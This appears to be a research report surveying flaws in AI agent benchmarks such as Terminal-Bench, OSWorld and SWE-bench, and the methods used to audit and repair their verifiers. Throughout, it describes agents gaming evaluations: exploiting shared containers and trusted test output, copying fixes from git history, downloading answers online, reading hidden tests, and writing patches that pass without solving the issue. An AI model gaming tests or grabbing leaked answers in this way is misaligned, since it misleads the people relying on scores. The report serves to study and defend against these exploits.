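For comparison, Zeng and colleagues made another version of the task by collecting attacks first and then repairing the verifier once. Claude Opus 5, with access to the verifier's code, got past that version in all three attempts but failed in all three against the version from the loop.

In another task, a fresh attempt exposed a problem that replaying saved solutions had missed. The agent had to write a command-line program that classifies images. A proposed repair narrowed the list of copied files, and all 11 saved solutions still passed. But the fresh agent's solution failed because it relied on a file no longer on the list. The fixer added the file, and then the saved solutions and a fresh one all passed.

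### Results on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks

The loop used GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than the three that later attacked the repaired tasks. The loop's recorded cost averaged $1.45 per task. The table shows the share of attempts in which Claude Opus 5, the most successful attacker, passed using each method.

| What Opus 5 was told to do | Original (%) | After separation (%) | After the loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
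| Solve the task honestly | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| Cheat, without hints | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Cheat, with descriptions of known exploits | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Cheat, with the verifier's code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |

The repaired tasks are much harder to exploit for an agent that can't see the verifier, and honest agents can still solve them. But with the verifier's code and three attempts, Opus 5 could still exploit 71.6 per cent of the tasks. The lower exploit rates for agents that can't see the verifier therefore can't be assumed to hold for benchmarks that publish their verifiers and give agents internet access.

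More rounds helped most against attackers who had the code. Their success rate was 76.8 per cent after two rounds and was still falling when the loop reached its limit. The rate for attackers without hints had dropped to 13.1 per cent by the fifth round and changed little afterwards.

Tests of a verifier have to include legitimate solutions, because a verifier can resist attacks simply by rejecting more work. When Zeng and colleagues removed the review, replay and fresh attempt, the success rate of attacks with the code fell from 63.1 to 57.5 per cent, but honest success also fell, to 71.2 per cent.

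The evidence is stronger for replay than for the fresh attempt. Honest success fell to 87.6 per cent without replay. Without the fresh attempt, it was 91.5 per cent, about the same as with the full loop, although the image task shows that a fresh attempt can catch a bad repair.

The loop works only on tasks that its own agents can solve, since every repair needs a successful fresh attempt. The results therefore provide little evidence about the hardest tasks, which are the most useful for telling the best agents apart.

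Honest success also held up less well on 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 92.5 to 84.5 per cent. Opus 5's attacks without hints still succeeded in 35.1 per cent of attempts on these tasks.

### What the June study found

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, published in June 2026 by some of the same researchers, used a simpler loop without separation, review or replay. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the loop cut the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks from 39 to 17 per cent when the model had no hints. When the model was given descriptions of known exploits, the rate fell only from 50 to 39 per cent.

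Honest success fell from 76.1 to 65.2 per cent, even though an agent had to solve the task after each repair. One success shows that the task is still solvable, but other good solutions may no longer pass. On one task, which involved debugging a logistic regression, the fixer added a test that compared part of the calculation with a reference. The test blocked agents that faked a successful result, but it also rejected some honest solutions that had changed the quantity being optimised.

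The October loop preserved honest solutions much better on its own tasks. Replay probably contributed, since removing it from that loop lowered honest success. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each safeguard helped.

On KernelBench, the June loop cut the success rate of known exploits from 62 per cent to zero. Two of the fixer's changes were too strict and rejected honest work. After the researchers prompted the fixer to relax them, the verifier no longer rejected honest work and still blocked all the known exploits. All the tasks in that part of KernelBench use the same verifier, so a repair for one could protect the others. The final verifier for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from the first task itself.

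That zero applies to attackers without the verifier's code. In October, Opus 5 also had no success on 53 KernelBench tasks after the loop when it did not have the code, but 81.1 per cent of its attempts succeeded when it had the code.

Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the verifier. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so distinguishing the two would require a different environment.

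### When patches don't hold

Wang and colleagues found a similar limit when they extended BenchJack to fix the exploits it found. A coding agent patched each of the ten benchmarks they had audited, and BenchJack then attacked them again. Almost all of the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks still exploitable after one round of patches (%) | Main remaining weakness |
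|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 6 | Accepts some short answers by loose text matching |
| OSWorld | 8 | Accepts an unsupported claim that a task is impossible |
| AgentBench | 15 | Runs some checks in the agent's environment |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23 | Trusts test output that submitted code can influence |
| NetArena | 69 | Runs the agent's code inside the verifier's process |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80 | Trusts test output that submitted code can influence |
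| SkillsBench | 90 | Agent and verifier share a container |
| Terminal-Bench | 95 | Agent and verifier share a container |
| MLE-bench | 99 | Answers can be recovered from public data |
| FrontierSWE | 100 | Agent and verifier share a container |

Wang and colleagues continued with the first four benchmarks in the table. After three rounds, BenchJack could no longer exploit any tasks in WebArena or OSWorld, and it could exploit fewer than 10 per cent of those in AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro. The other benchmarks needed a new design. The best predictor of whether patches held was whether the verifier read data produced by a process, user account or container separate from the agent's.

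Reaching zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit, and it has missed many in other benchmarks.

The loop that Wang and colleagues describe also never has an honest agent attempt the repaired tasks, so a patch could reject good work unnoticed. For example, an agent could pass some OSWorld tasks by immediately declaring them impossible. The first patch required at least three other actions before that declaration. BenchJack could still exploit the tasks, because the number of actions doesn't show whether the agent investigated. The patch would also fail an honest agent that recognized an impossible task after fewer than three other actions.

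The patch to MLE-bench removed the private answers from the agent's container, but the test data still contained the row identifiers from the original public competitions. An agent could use these identifiers to look up the answers in the public data, whether or not it ran together with the verifier. Preventing this would require new test sets with anonymous identifiers.

### Blocking the information as well as the route

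Luo and colleagues distinguish a route from the information it leads to. A route is closed when the recorded exploit no longer works. To test whether the information is still reachable, they run fresh agents on the repaired task and read their trajectories. They describe three repairs.

In a task from SWE-bench Pro, an agent copied the published fix from the project's git history. A person and an automated system each wrote a repair that removed the fix from the environment. After either repair, the recorded exploit failed and fresh agents passed legitimately. The task's settings also contained the fix's identifier, but the harness never used that field, so editing it alone would have changed nothing.

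In a task from Agents' Last Exam, three models each downloaded a finished description of the robot they were supposed to reconstruct. They had found it in different places online, so blocking one address would not have been enough, and Luo and colleagues cut off outside network access. None of the nine new attempts reached the description, and only one passed.

That pass shows the task can still be solved honestly. But the repair also removed legitimate help. The successful agent couldn't install a library for reading 3D shapes, so it wrote its own program to do it. The task may therefore be harder partly because agents lost ordinary tools, not only because they lost the answer.

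The remaining repair, also on a SWE-bench Pro task, blocked access to a protected version of the code in the git history. Replaying the recorded commands suggested that the block had worked, but a readable copy of the hidden test was still elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. After Luo and colleagues deleted the copy, two models made another set of attempts. One attempt passed legitimately, and none reached the protected content.

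A few attempts that find no leak are weak evidence that nothing else is exposed. If an agent has a one-in-seven chance of finding a leak on each independent attempt, the chance that eight attempts all miss it is (6/7)⁸, or 29 per cent. Luo and colleagues therefore claim only that the agents they ran didn't reach the information in the attempts allowed.

### Automated checks for mismatched parts

Most of the checks described so far require running solutions or agents. Automated auditors can find some faults with less effort by reading a task's files and comparing its parts. *AgentSuite*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, presents COBA, an auditor that combines fixed rules with review by a language model. It looks for mismatches among the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules.

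For the sales report, such an audit could reveal that the policy names the ledger while the expected figures come from the tracker. Running the reference solution might not expose this error, because the solution could also use the tracker and pass. On widely used benchmarks, COBA's findings closely matched those of expert reviewers, and COBA also found problems that people tend to miss. The paper reports that flawed tasks can change models' results.

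*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a similar tool, BenchGuard, which compares the instruction, reference solution, verifier and environment. It can also use agents' solutions or trajectories as evidence. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) audits 168 benchmarks with a system that needs only each benchmark's name and a link to its files.

Checking a task's parts for mismatches can miss a task that is consistent but doesn't test the intended skill, such as the sales task without a cancelled order.

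Automated audits are also useful after release, because a task can break when outside software changes. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re built a system to check Terminal-Bench 2.0 continuously, using automated tests and a model judge. Repairing the defects it found produced version 2.1.

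## How often is correct work marked as failed, and how far do grading errors move a score?

Even widely used benchmarks fail some correct work. In July 2026, Dong and colleagues audited 150 failures recorded by five benchmarks that test agents on websites or desktop software. They found that 23 (15.3 per cent) had been wrongly recorded. In 16 cases (10.7 per cent), the agent had completed the task but the verifier rejected its work. The other seven (4.7 per cent) came from broken tasks that no agent could have completed in the environment supplied.

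### The audit of 150 failures

Dong and colleagues sampled published trajectories rather than running agents themselves. They took 93 from the collection that Lù and colleagues had assembled to test model judges and 57 from a repaired version of OSWorld.

Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently read all 150 trajectories, including the screenshots. They labelled each one a genuine failure, a false failure, a broken task or unclear, and recorded the type of mistake in each genuine failure. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the trajectories without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the label or the type of mistake, plus 30 on which they had agreed. If the two groups agreed, their label was final. If not, a majority vote decided. The other 46 trajectories kept the label that both models had given.

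| Benchmark | What agents do | Failures audited | False failures | Broken tasks | Wrong failures (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Use copies of websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7 | 10–42 |
| AssistantBench | Answer questions from the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7 | 10–42 |
| OSWorld | Use desktop software | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5 | 10–29 |
| VisualWebArena | Do web tasks that involve images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0 | 5–32 |
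| WorkArena | Carry out office workflows | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0–14 |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3 | 10–22 |

The last column gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each sample, calculated with the Wilson formula that the audit uses for its overall figure. The ranges are wide because the samples are small. WorkArena's true rate could be as high as 14 per cent even though the audit found no wrong failures there, and the ranges for the other four benchmarks overlap so much that their order is uncertain.

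These intervals don't include uncertainty about the labels. Of the 104 failed trajectories that everyone labelled, Claude Sonnet judged that 7.7 per cent had been wrongly marked as failures. GPT-5.5 and one group of people each put the figure at 13.5 per cent, and the other group put it at 20.2 per cent. This set was harder to label than the full sample because it contained every trajectory on which the models had disagreed.

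The labels also depended on whether the models had the screenshots. GPT-5.5 found 14 false failures with them and 8 without, while Claude Sonnet found 10 with them and 6 without. An audit that uses only text logs could therefore miss many false failures.

The audit can't show whether the benchmarks' scores were too low overall, because it sampled only attempts marked as failed and so couldn't find false passes. If a benchmark wrongly fails ten attempts and wrongly passes ten others, its score is still correct. Measuring false passes requires a sample of passes, like the one Luo and colleagues audited.

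### One expected answer where several are valid

In WebArena, all five cases of correct work marked as failed came from checks that compared the agent's answer with expected text. In one, the agent looked through the top ten posts about books and correctly identified the five that recommend a single book, but the verifier marked its answer as failed.

An ambiguous question can have more than one right answer. Zhu and colleagues give an example from BIRD, which tests agents on database queries. The question asks for the name, independence year and surface area of the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, one reasonable query returns all of them and another returns just one. BIRD compares the agent's result with that of a single reference query, so it marks one of these two reasonable queries wrong.

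OSWorld had many tasks of this kind. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which announced the repaired version, describes a task that asked the agent to join two data files without saying what to do with the header rows. Another asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document but didn't make clear whether to change the blank line between them. The lab had also marked a task in the code editor VS Code as impossible because the benchmark's developers hadn't thought of using an extension.

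The lab mostly repaired such tasks by making the verifier accept more solutions, and changed the instructions only when necessary, to keep scores as comparable as possible with earlier scores. Tests for code can reject valid solutions for the same reason.

### Websites that change

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section no longer worked. The websites had changed their layouts, addresses or functions, but the verifiers still checked for elements of the old pages. They estimated that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points in that section. Since 13 is 28 per cent of 46, that estimate is an upper limit, which assumes that UI-TARS would otherwise have passed all 13 tasks. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, the same 13 could lower a score by at most 3.5 points.

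XLANG Lab released its repairs in July 2025, after about ten people spent two months working through more than 300 reported problems. The team updated the checks for websites that had changed, replaced some sites that blocked automated visitors, and flagged tasks likely to break again. The lab had already spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before the original release.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, later reviewed every task and judged that about 10 per cent still had serious errors. About 10 per cent also relied on live data from the internet. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York. Its verifier checks elements at exact positions in the structure of a TripAdvisor page, so a redesign of the site could make the task impossible to pass. Another task is to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the verifier also requires both times to be set to noon,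 which isn't in the instruction.

Some of the remaining errors raise scores. In one task, a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The verifier accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10 per cent.

Dong and colleagues drew their OSWorld sample from the repaired version, and 10 of the sample's 57 failures were still wrong. One task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. In AssistantBench, which depends on the live web, all five wrong failures came from broken tasks. In one, a search for a place to eat, the first search engine returned an error and the second required proof that the visitor was human.

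Repairs also make scores from different dates harder to compare. Epoch AI reports that OSWorld's developers have changed the instructions of another 10 per cent of tasks since July 2025. An agent's score can therefore rise because the tasks became easier to pass. *OSWorld 2.0* avoids much of this problem by hosting its own copies of 31 websites. Its developers put each correction into a new numbered release and advise against comparing scores across releases.

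### Two strict checks in OSWorld 2.0

Even when a benchmark hosts its websites, its verifier can be too strict, and Shi and colleagues criticise two OSWorld 2.0 tasks for this. In task 010, the agent must find an approval letter among decoys in its emails, then compile a checklist covering ten files. The verifier makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, a state-of-the-art model scored 0 on this task and two weaker models scored 1.

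The stronger model may have made a real mistake, so that result doesn't prove that the verifier was wrong. Shi and colleagues don't describe what the model submitted. OSWorld 2.0's developers list task 010 among those that need an exact final state or format, and say that it penalises agents that don't check their work. From a score of 0, readers can't tell whether the model got one entry wrong or did nothing useful. Scoring is more detailed in most of the benchmark, with an average of 27 scored checkpoints per task.

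Task 018 asks the agent to schedule a meeting by email and calendar. Shi and colleagues report that an agent can succeed and still score zero because it took a slightly different path, formatted something differently or got the time slightly wrong. Failing an agent for its path or formatting is a false failure if the right people have the right meeting in their calendars. The time difference may be a real error, since a meeting at 2:05 is wrong if the user asked for 2:00.

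Before release, the developers looked for checks that rejected acceptable work. When they found one, they loosened it if the task had a limited number of valid outputs. Otherwise, they made the instruction more specific or removed the task. One wrong verdict among the 108 tasks changes the completion rate by 0.9 percentage points.

### How to correct a score

If auditors have measured both kinds of error, readers can estimate what the score would have been without them. Let p be the observed pass rate, g the share of passes that are unearned and w the share of failures that are wrong. The passes that should stand make up p(1 − g) of all attempts. The failures that should have been passes make up (1 − p)w. Adding them gives

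corrected score = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)w

Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 attempts, with g = 0.10 and w = 0.15. On average, 7 of the 70 passes are unearned (g) and 4.5 of the 30 failures are correct work marked as failed (w). The corrected score is 0.70 − 0.07 + 0.045, or 67.5 per cent. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so this is only 2.5 percentage points below the reported score.

With the same error rates, an agent that passes 20 of 100 attempts keeps 18 of those passes and gains 12 from its 80 failures. Its corrected score is 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30, which is 50 per cent higher than the observed 0.20. At these rates, the errors cancel out when the observed score p = w / (g + w) = 0.60. Observed scores above 0.60 are too high, and those below it are too low.

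The correction is only as precise as the error rates used in it. Even if g is exactly right, the second agent's corrected score could be anywhere from 26 to 36 per cent as w varies across the audit's overall interval of 10.4 to 22.0 per cent.

The formula also counts a broken task as a success, although the agent never completed it. A stricter method adds back only the false failures and removes the broken tasks from the total. If 8 of the second agent's 12 wrong failures are false failures and 4 come from broken tasks, it has 18 + 8 = 26 successes in 96 valid attempts, or 27.1 per cent.

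Subtracting every unearned pass gives an estimate of how often the agent did the intended work. This can understate how often it could have done that work, because an agent that copied an answer might have solved the task without it.

Zhu and colleagues use a special case of the formula in which both error rates equal e:

corrected score = e + (1 − 2e)p

On BIRD, where a check of 500 tasks had found 11.65 per cent of the reference queries to be wrong, the method lowers the top score from 74.9 to 69.1 per cent. The uncertainty is so large that the leading system's true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 13th. The method also raises the lowest score from 6.3 to 16.5 per cent. That increase is hard to believe, because a weak system's answer can be wrong even when the reference query is wrong too. Auditors therefore need to check the verdicts on agents' answers as well as the answer key.

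### When two agents change places

If g and w are the same for every agent, the correction can't change the ranking unless the errors are so common that g + w reaches 1. Rearranging the formula shows why:

corrected score = w + (1 − g − w)p

With g = 0.10 and w = 0.15, every difference between agents shrinks by 25 per cent. The 50-point gap between the two agents above becomes 37.5 points, but their order stays the same.

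Grading errors can change the ranking of agents when the error rates differ between them. In this invented example, agent A often finds leaked answers, while agent B often solves tasks in ways that the verifier doesn't recognise.

| Out of 100 attempts | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed passes | 60 | 50 |
| Unearned passes | 12 (g = 0.20) | 5 (g = 0.10) |
| Wrong failures | 4 (w = 0.10) | 10 (w = 0.20) |
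| Corrected passes | 60 − 12 + 4 = 52 | 50 − 5 + 10 = 55 |

Agent A leads by ten points on the leaderboard but trails by three once scores are corrected for grading errors. Applying the average error rates to both agents would have left A ahead.

Real error rates can differ more than this. In Lù and colleagues' study, WebArena's programs scored the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent 24 points lower than the experts did, so at least 35 per cent of the agent's recorded failures must have been marked wrongly. For the Llama 3.3 agent, the gap was 4 points and the minimum is 5 per cent.

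### Why error rates don't carry over to other benchmarks

There is no evidence that the audit's 15.3 per cent error rate for failures applies to *OSWorld 2.0*, where it would add 8.5 points to Claude Opus 5's leaderboard score of 44.3 per cent. The audit didn't cover OSWorld 2.0, and its rate is an average over benchmarks with different weaknesses. WebArena marked correct work as failed because of text matching, and AssistantBench did so because of the live web. OSWorld 2.0 hosts its own websites, which should reduce the second problem, but its long tasks have many checkpoints where a verifier could make a mistake.

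The rate also depends on how capable the agents are, even on the same benchmark. Suppose 5 of 100 tasks are impossible. They make up 6 per cent of the failures of an agent that passes 20 tasks, but a third of the failures of an agent that passes 85. When OSWorld was relaunched in July 2025, the best agent passed 60.8 per cent of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 has since reached 83.5 per cent. An audit of older agents could greatly understate the share of a current agent's failures that are wrong.

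The number of unearned passes also varies with the agent's instructions, its internet access and what the auditor counts as one. An error rate is reliable only for the agent, benchmark release and settings that the auditors examined.

### What a benchmark should publish

To make the correction, readers need g and w for each agent, estimated from random samples of both its passes and its failures. The benchmark should report the sample sizes and intervals, and count false failures separately from broken tasks. Estimating a rate near 15 per cent to within 5 points takes about 200 failures. Many agents have fewer than that on a whole benchmark, so auditors can check them all. For example, an agent that completes 80 per cent of OSWorld 2.0 would have about 22 failures.

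In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask developers to describe how they looked for flaws, estimate the effect of those they couldn't remove, report statistical uncertainty and explain how to interpret the scores. When they assessed the original OSWorld, they found neither an estimate of the effect of flaws nor a measure of uncertainty. Dong and colleagues recommend that developers also report how often their verifiers reject correct work, and publish complete trajectories with screenshots so that others can check the labels.

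Readers also need to know which release and which tasks a score covers. Most evaluations of OSWorld leave out eight tasks that need a Google account, according to Epoch AI. If an evaluator counted those tasks as failures, even a perfect agent could score only 97.8 per cent.

Claude Opus 5 has at least three partial-credit scores on OSWorld 2.0. The benchmark's leaderboard lists 77.7 per cent. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists 70.6 per cent from Anthropic and 70.2 per cent from OpenAI's table for an offline subset of the tasks. An error rate measured in one of these evaluations may not apply to the others.

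The most useful thing to publish is a label for every attempt, alongside the verifier's original result. Readers could then count the successes, decide how to treat broken tasks and unearned passes, and see which agents' scores the errors had raised or lowered.

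## What has SWE-bench shown about tests as a definition of a correct fix?

SWE-bench counts a bug as fixed when an agent's patch passes the tests the software's developers wrote for their own fix. Researchers have repeatedly audited and repaired the benchmark since 2024 and found that these tests can reject good patches and accept bad ones. Agents could also tamper with the reported test results or, in SWE-bench Pro, copy fixes from a project's history, but the tests can misjudge patches even when agents do neither.

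### How a SWE-bench task is made

Each task starts with an issue, a problem reported to one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The project's developers later fixed it through a pull request, a proposed code change that other developers review before accepting it. The pull request contained both the fix and tests.

To make the task, SWE-bench takes the code as it was before the fix. The agent gets this code and the text of the issue, but it doesn't see the tests or the developers' fix, which serves as the reference solution. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the verifier then runs two groups of tests on the agent's patch:

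- **Tests for the issue** fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix.
- **Regression tests** pass both before and after the developers' fix, so a failure suggests that the agent's patch has broken something else.

The agent passes only if its patch passes every test in both groups.

This method turned existing code into 2,294 tasks without anyone writing a verifier for each. But the developers wrote their tests to check one fix they could already see. They had no reason to allow for a different fix, or to look for mistakes they hadn't made. The issues weren't written as complete specifications either, and developers often settle the details in later discussions that the agent can't read.

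### One test that is too narrow and one that is too weak

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has a test that is too narrow. A user reported that the diagrams pylint draws of other programs ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called get_annotation, and their test file imports that function by name.

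The issue doesn't mention the function name that the test file imports. If an agent puts equivalent code in a function with a different name, the diagrams come out right, but the test file stops with an import error before it checks any of them, so a correct fix is counted as a failure.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is too weak. The task concerns a function in seaborn, a charting library, that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The issue required the function to handle missing data, but the developers' test covered only data in which both x and y were missing.

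One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. With five points, the patch works if the third lacks both values, because four x values and four y values remain. If the third point lacks only its x value, four x values and five y values remain, and the patch raises an error. The patch was a false pass because it passed the benchmark without resolving the issue.

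### Human screening in 2024

OpenAI first repaired the benchmark by removing unfair tasks. It had 93 software developers examine 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewing each task independently. The reviewers rated, from 0 to 3, how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer rated it 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major problem.

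The reviewers flagged 38.3 per cent of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1 per cent for unfair tests. In one task, the test required a warning in the developers' exact wording, although the issue hadn't asked for any warning. The screening removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks, and OpenAI released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o's best score with open-source agent software rose from 16 per cent on the original benchmark to 33.2 per cent on Verified. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones. By early 2026, the best models scored about 80 per cent.

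The screening was less suited to finding weak tests. Reviewers had to rate whether the tests would reject valid solutions, but a general comment was the only place to report that the tests would accept wrong ones.

### UTBoost adds tests

UTBoost looks for weak tests in SWE-bench by having a language model write additional tests based on the issue, the code and the existing tests. It runs the new tests on the developers' fix and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. If the results differ, two of the researchers check whether the original tests had missed something.

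Yu, Zhu and colleagues found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks (5.2 per cent). Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the tests for those tasks, and 92 of the patches (15.7 per cent) were wrong.

They also found errors in the program that reads the test results. When a result ran over two lines, the program could record a description of the test as its name. A corrected version exposed 79 wrong patches. Together, the two repairs exposed 169 distinct wrong patches and changed the rank of 24.4 per cent of the leaderboard's entries.

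The 5.2 per cent is a minimum, because the method detects a weak test only if an agent makes a mistake that the test misses but one of the new tests catches.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

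| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks (%) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5 | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8 | 26 |
| Other | 5.1 | 7 |
| All | 59.4 | 82 |

The pylint task belongs in the first row, and a task from the mathematics library SymPy belongs in the second. The developers' pull request for the SymPy task fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the agent receives the description of only one.

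The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4 per cent of the 500. If an agent could pass none of them fairly, its highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so there was little room for honest improvement.

Some models passed flawed tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that isn't explicitly requested in the issue. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

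OpenAI looked for more signs of such memorisation by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. An unfair test can therefore favour a model that has memorised the fix over one that works out a valid solution from the issue. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

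### SWE-ABS rejects one in five passing patches

OpenAI's audit focused on tasks that a strong model often failed, so it could provide little evidence about wrong patches that passed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified.

Their system first writes tests for the parts of the code that the developers' fix affects. It then creates plausible but wrong versions of that fix, finds those that still pass, and writes tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.8 per cent), including at least one on 251 of the 500 tasks. The table shows the top five agents in the original ranking.

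| Agent | Original score (%) | Score with added tests (%) | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 62.2 | 1 to 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 65.4 | 2 to 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 61.2 | 3 to 8 |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 63.8 | 4 to 3 |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 61.8 | 5 to 6 |

Across all 30 agents, scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. Some of that fall may be unfair to the agents, because new tests based on the developers' fix can also be too narrow. The researchers inspected their tests by hand and found 53 tasks where the tests required details specific to that fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. When they left out the added tests for those 53 tasks, the average fall was 11.2 points.

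Even a corrected test can be debatable. In a Django task, the agent had to change how a database password reaches another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. The added test uses a password that isn't text and rejects 25 patches that leave out the conversion. Yu, Cao and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords. A Django developer might call the failure a bug, or might say that nobody needs to support such passwords.

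Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often a patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix is actually wrong. The study ran both on the same inputs. Of 873 agent-written patches that had passed their tests, 169 (19.4 per cent) gave a different result from the developers' fix on a case that the issue described. A model reviewed those cases and judged only 60 patches (6.9 per cent of the 873) to be wrong. Most of the other differences were harmless, such as changes in ordering or formatting. The patches came from a training set, so these rates don't apply to SWE-ABS, but they show why a rejection by an added test needs checking.

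Repairing narrow tests can raise scores just as sharply. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, repaired the tests for 63 tasks without changing the task descriptions, then regraded the same patches. The pass rate for Claude Opus 5.5 rose by 38.1 percentage points. All 63 tasks had needed repair, so the effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller.

### The same problems in SWE-bench Pro

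When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks from 11 projects. Its tasks are longer, and people supplemented each issue with written requirements and a description of any new interfaces. These additions should prevent failures like the one in pylint, where the agent had no way to know a function's name.

The best score on this benchmark rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), and five human engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent).

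The flaws were overly strict tests, instructions that left out requirements, instructions that misled the agent, and tests that missed part of the requested change. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the engineers' most common label was incomplete tests, compared with 4.1 per cent for the AI agents. SWE-ABS had already found weak tests in SWE-bench Pro, and the tests it added lowered scores on a sample of 150 tasks by 16.5 points on average. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark and called for benchmarks that experienced developers design for the purpose.

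Two repaired versions followed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which revised 102 tasks, blocked code-sharing sites and hid test files from the agent. With these leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes, a net loss of 171 passes, or 23 percentage points if the model attempted all 731 tasks. This comparison shows the effect of blocking leaks but doesn't isolate the effect of revising the tasks.

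For V2, Dan and colleagues reviewed the whole benchmark. They repaired 391 tasks and removed 89.

| Flaw | Usual effect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | Correct work fails | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | Correct work fails | 10 | 5 |
| The verifier or environment is faulty | Correct work fails | 228 | 19 |
| The instruction gives away the solution or test details | The task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
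| Tests miss part of the change | Incomplete work passes | 1 | 33 |
| Other | – | 15 | 6 |

The engineers required each instruction to state any behaviour the tests check, but not how the developers implemented it. They corrected instructions and never changed a test to match one. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix, then had to solve the task from the new instruction. The engineers kept the corrected instruction only if that solution passed the tests.

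In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the test expected "Sample" for a folder called Sample.app, but the instruction didn't say to remove ".app". No agent had passed the original task in the earlier trials. After the engineers added this detail to the instruction, all five systems in the comparison passed.

Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4 per cent on the 642 tasks in V2, and the lowest-scoring of the 11 systems tested, which is based on Claude Haiku 5.5, scores 87.2 per cent. These scores aren't directly comparable with those on the original benchmark, because V2 also removed tasks, cut off internet access and moved the tests to a clean container.

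V2 did much less about weak tests. The engineers removed most of the tasks where they noticed missing checks, but they didn't write new tests to fill the gaps. Rajan had a model try to write patches that passed without solving the issue, and it succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled V2 tasks. Opus 5's score therefore shows that it can pass nearly all the tests, but some of its passing patches may still be wrong. Ordinary agents probably write such patches much less often than a model that is trying to. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, a model reviewer judged only 12 of 1,344 passing patches to be wrong.

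### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

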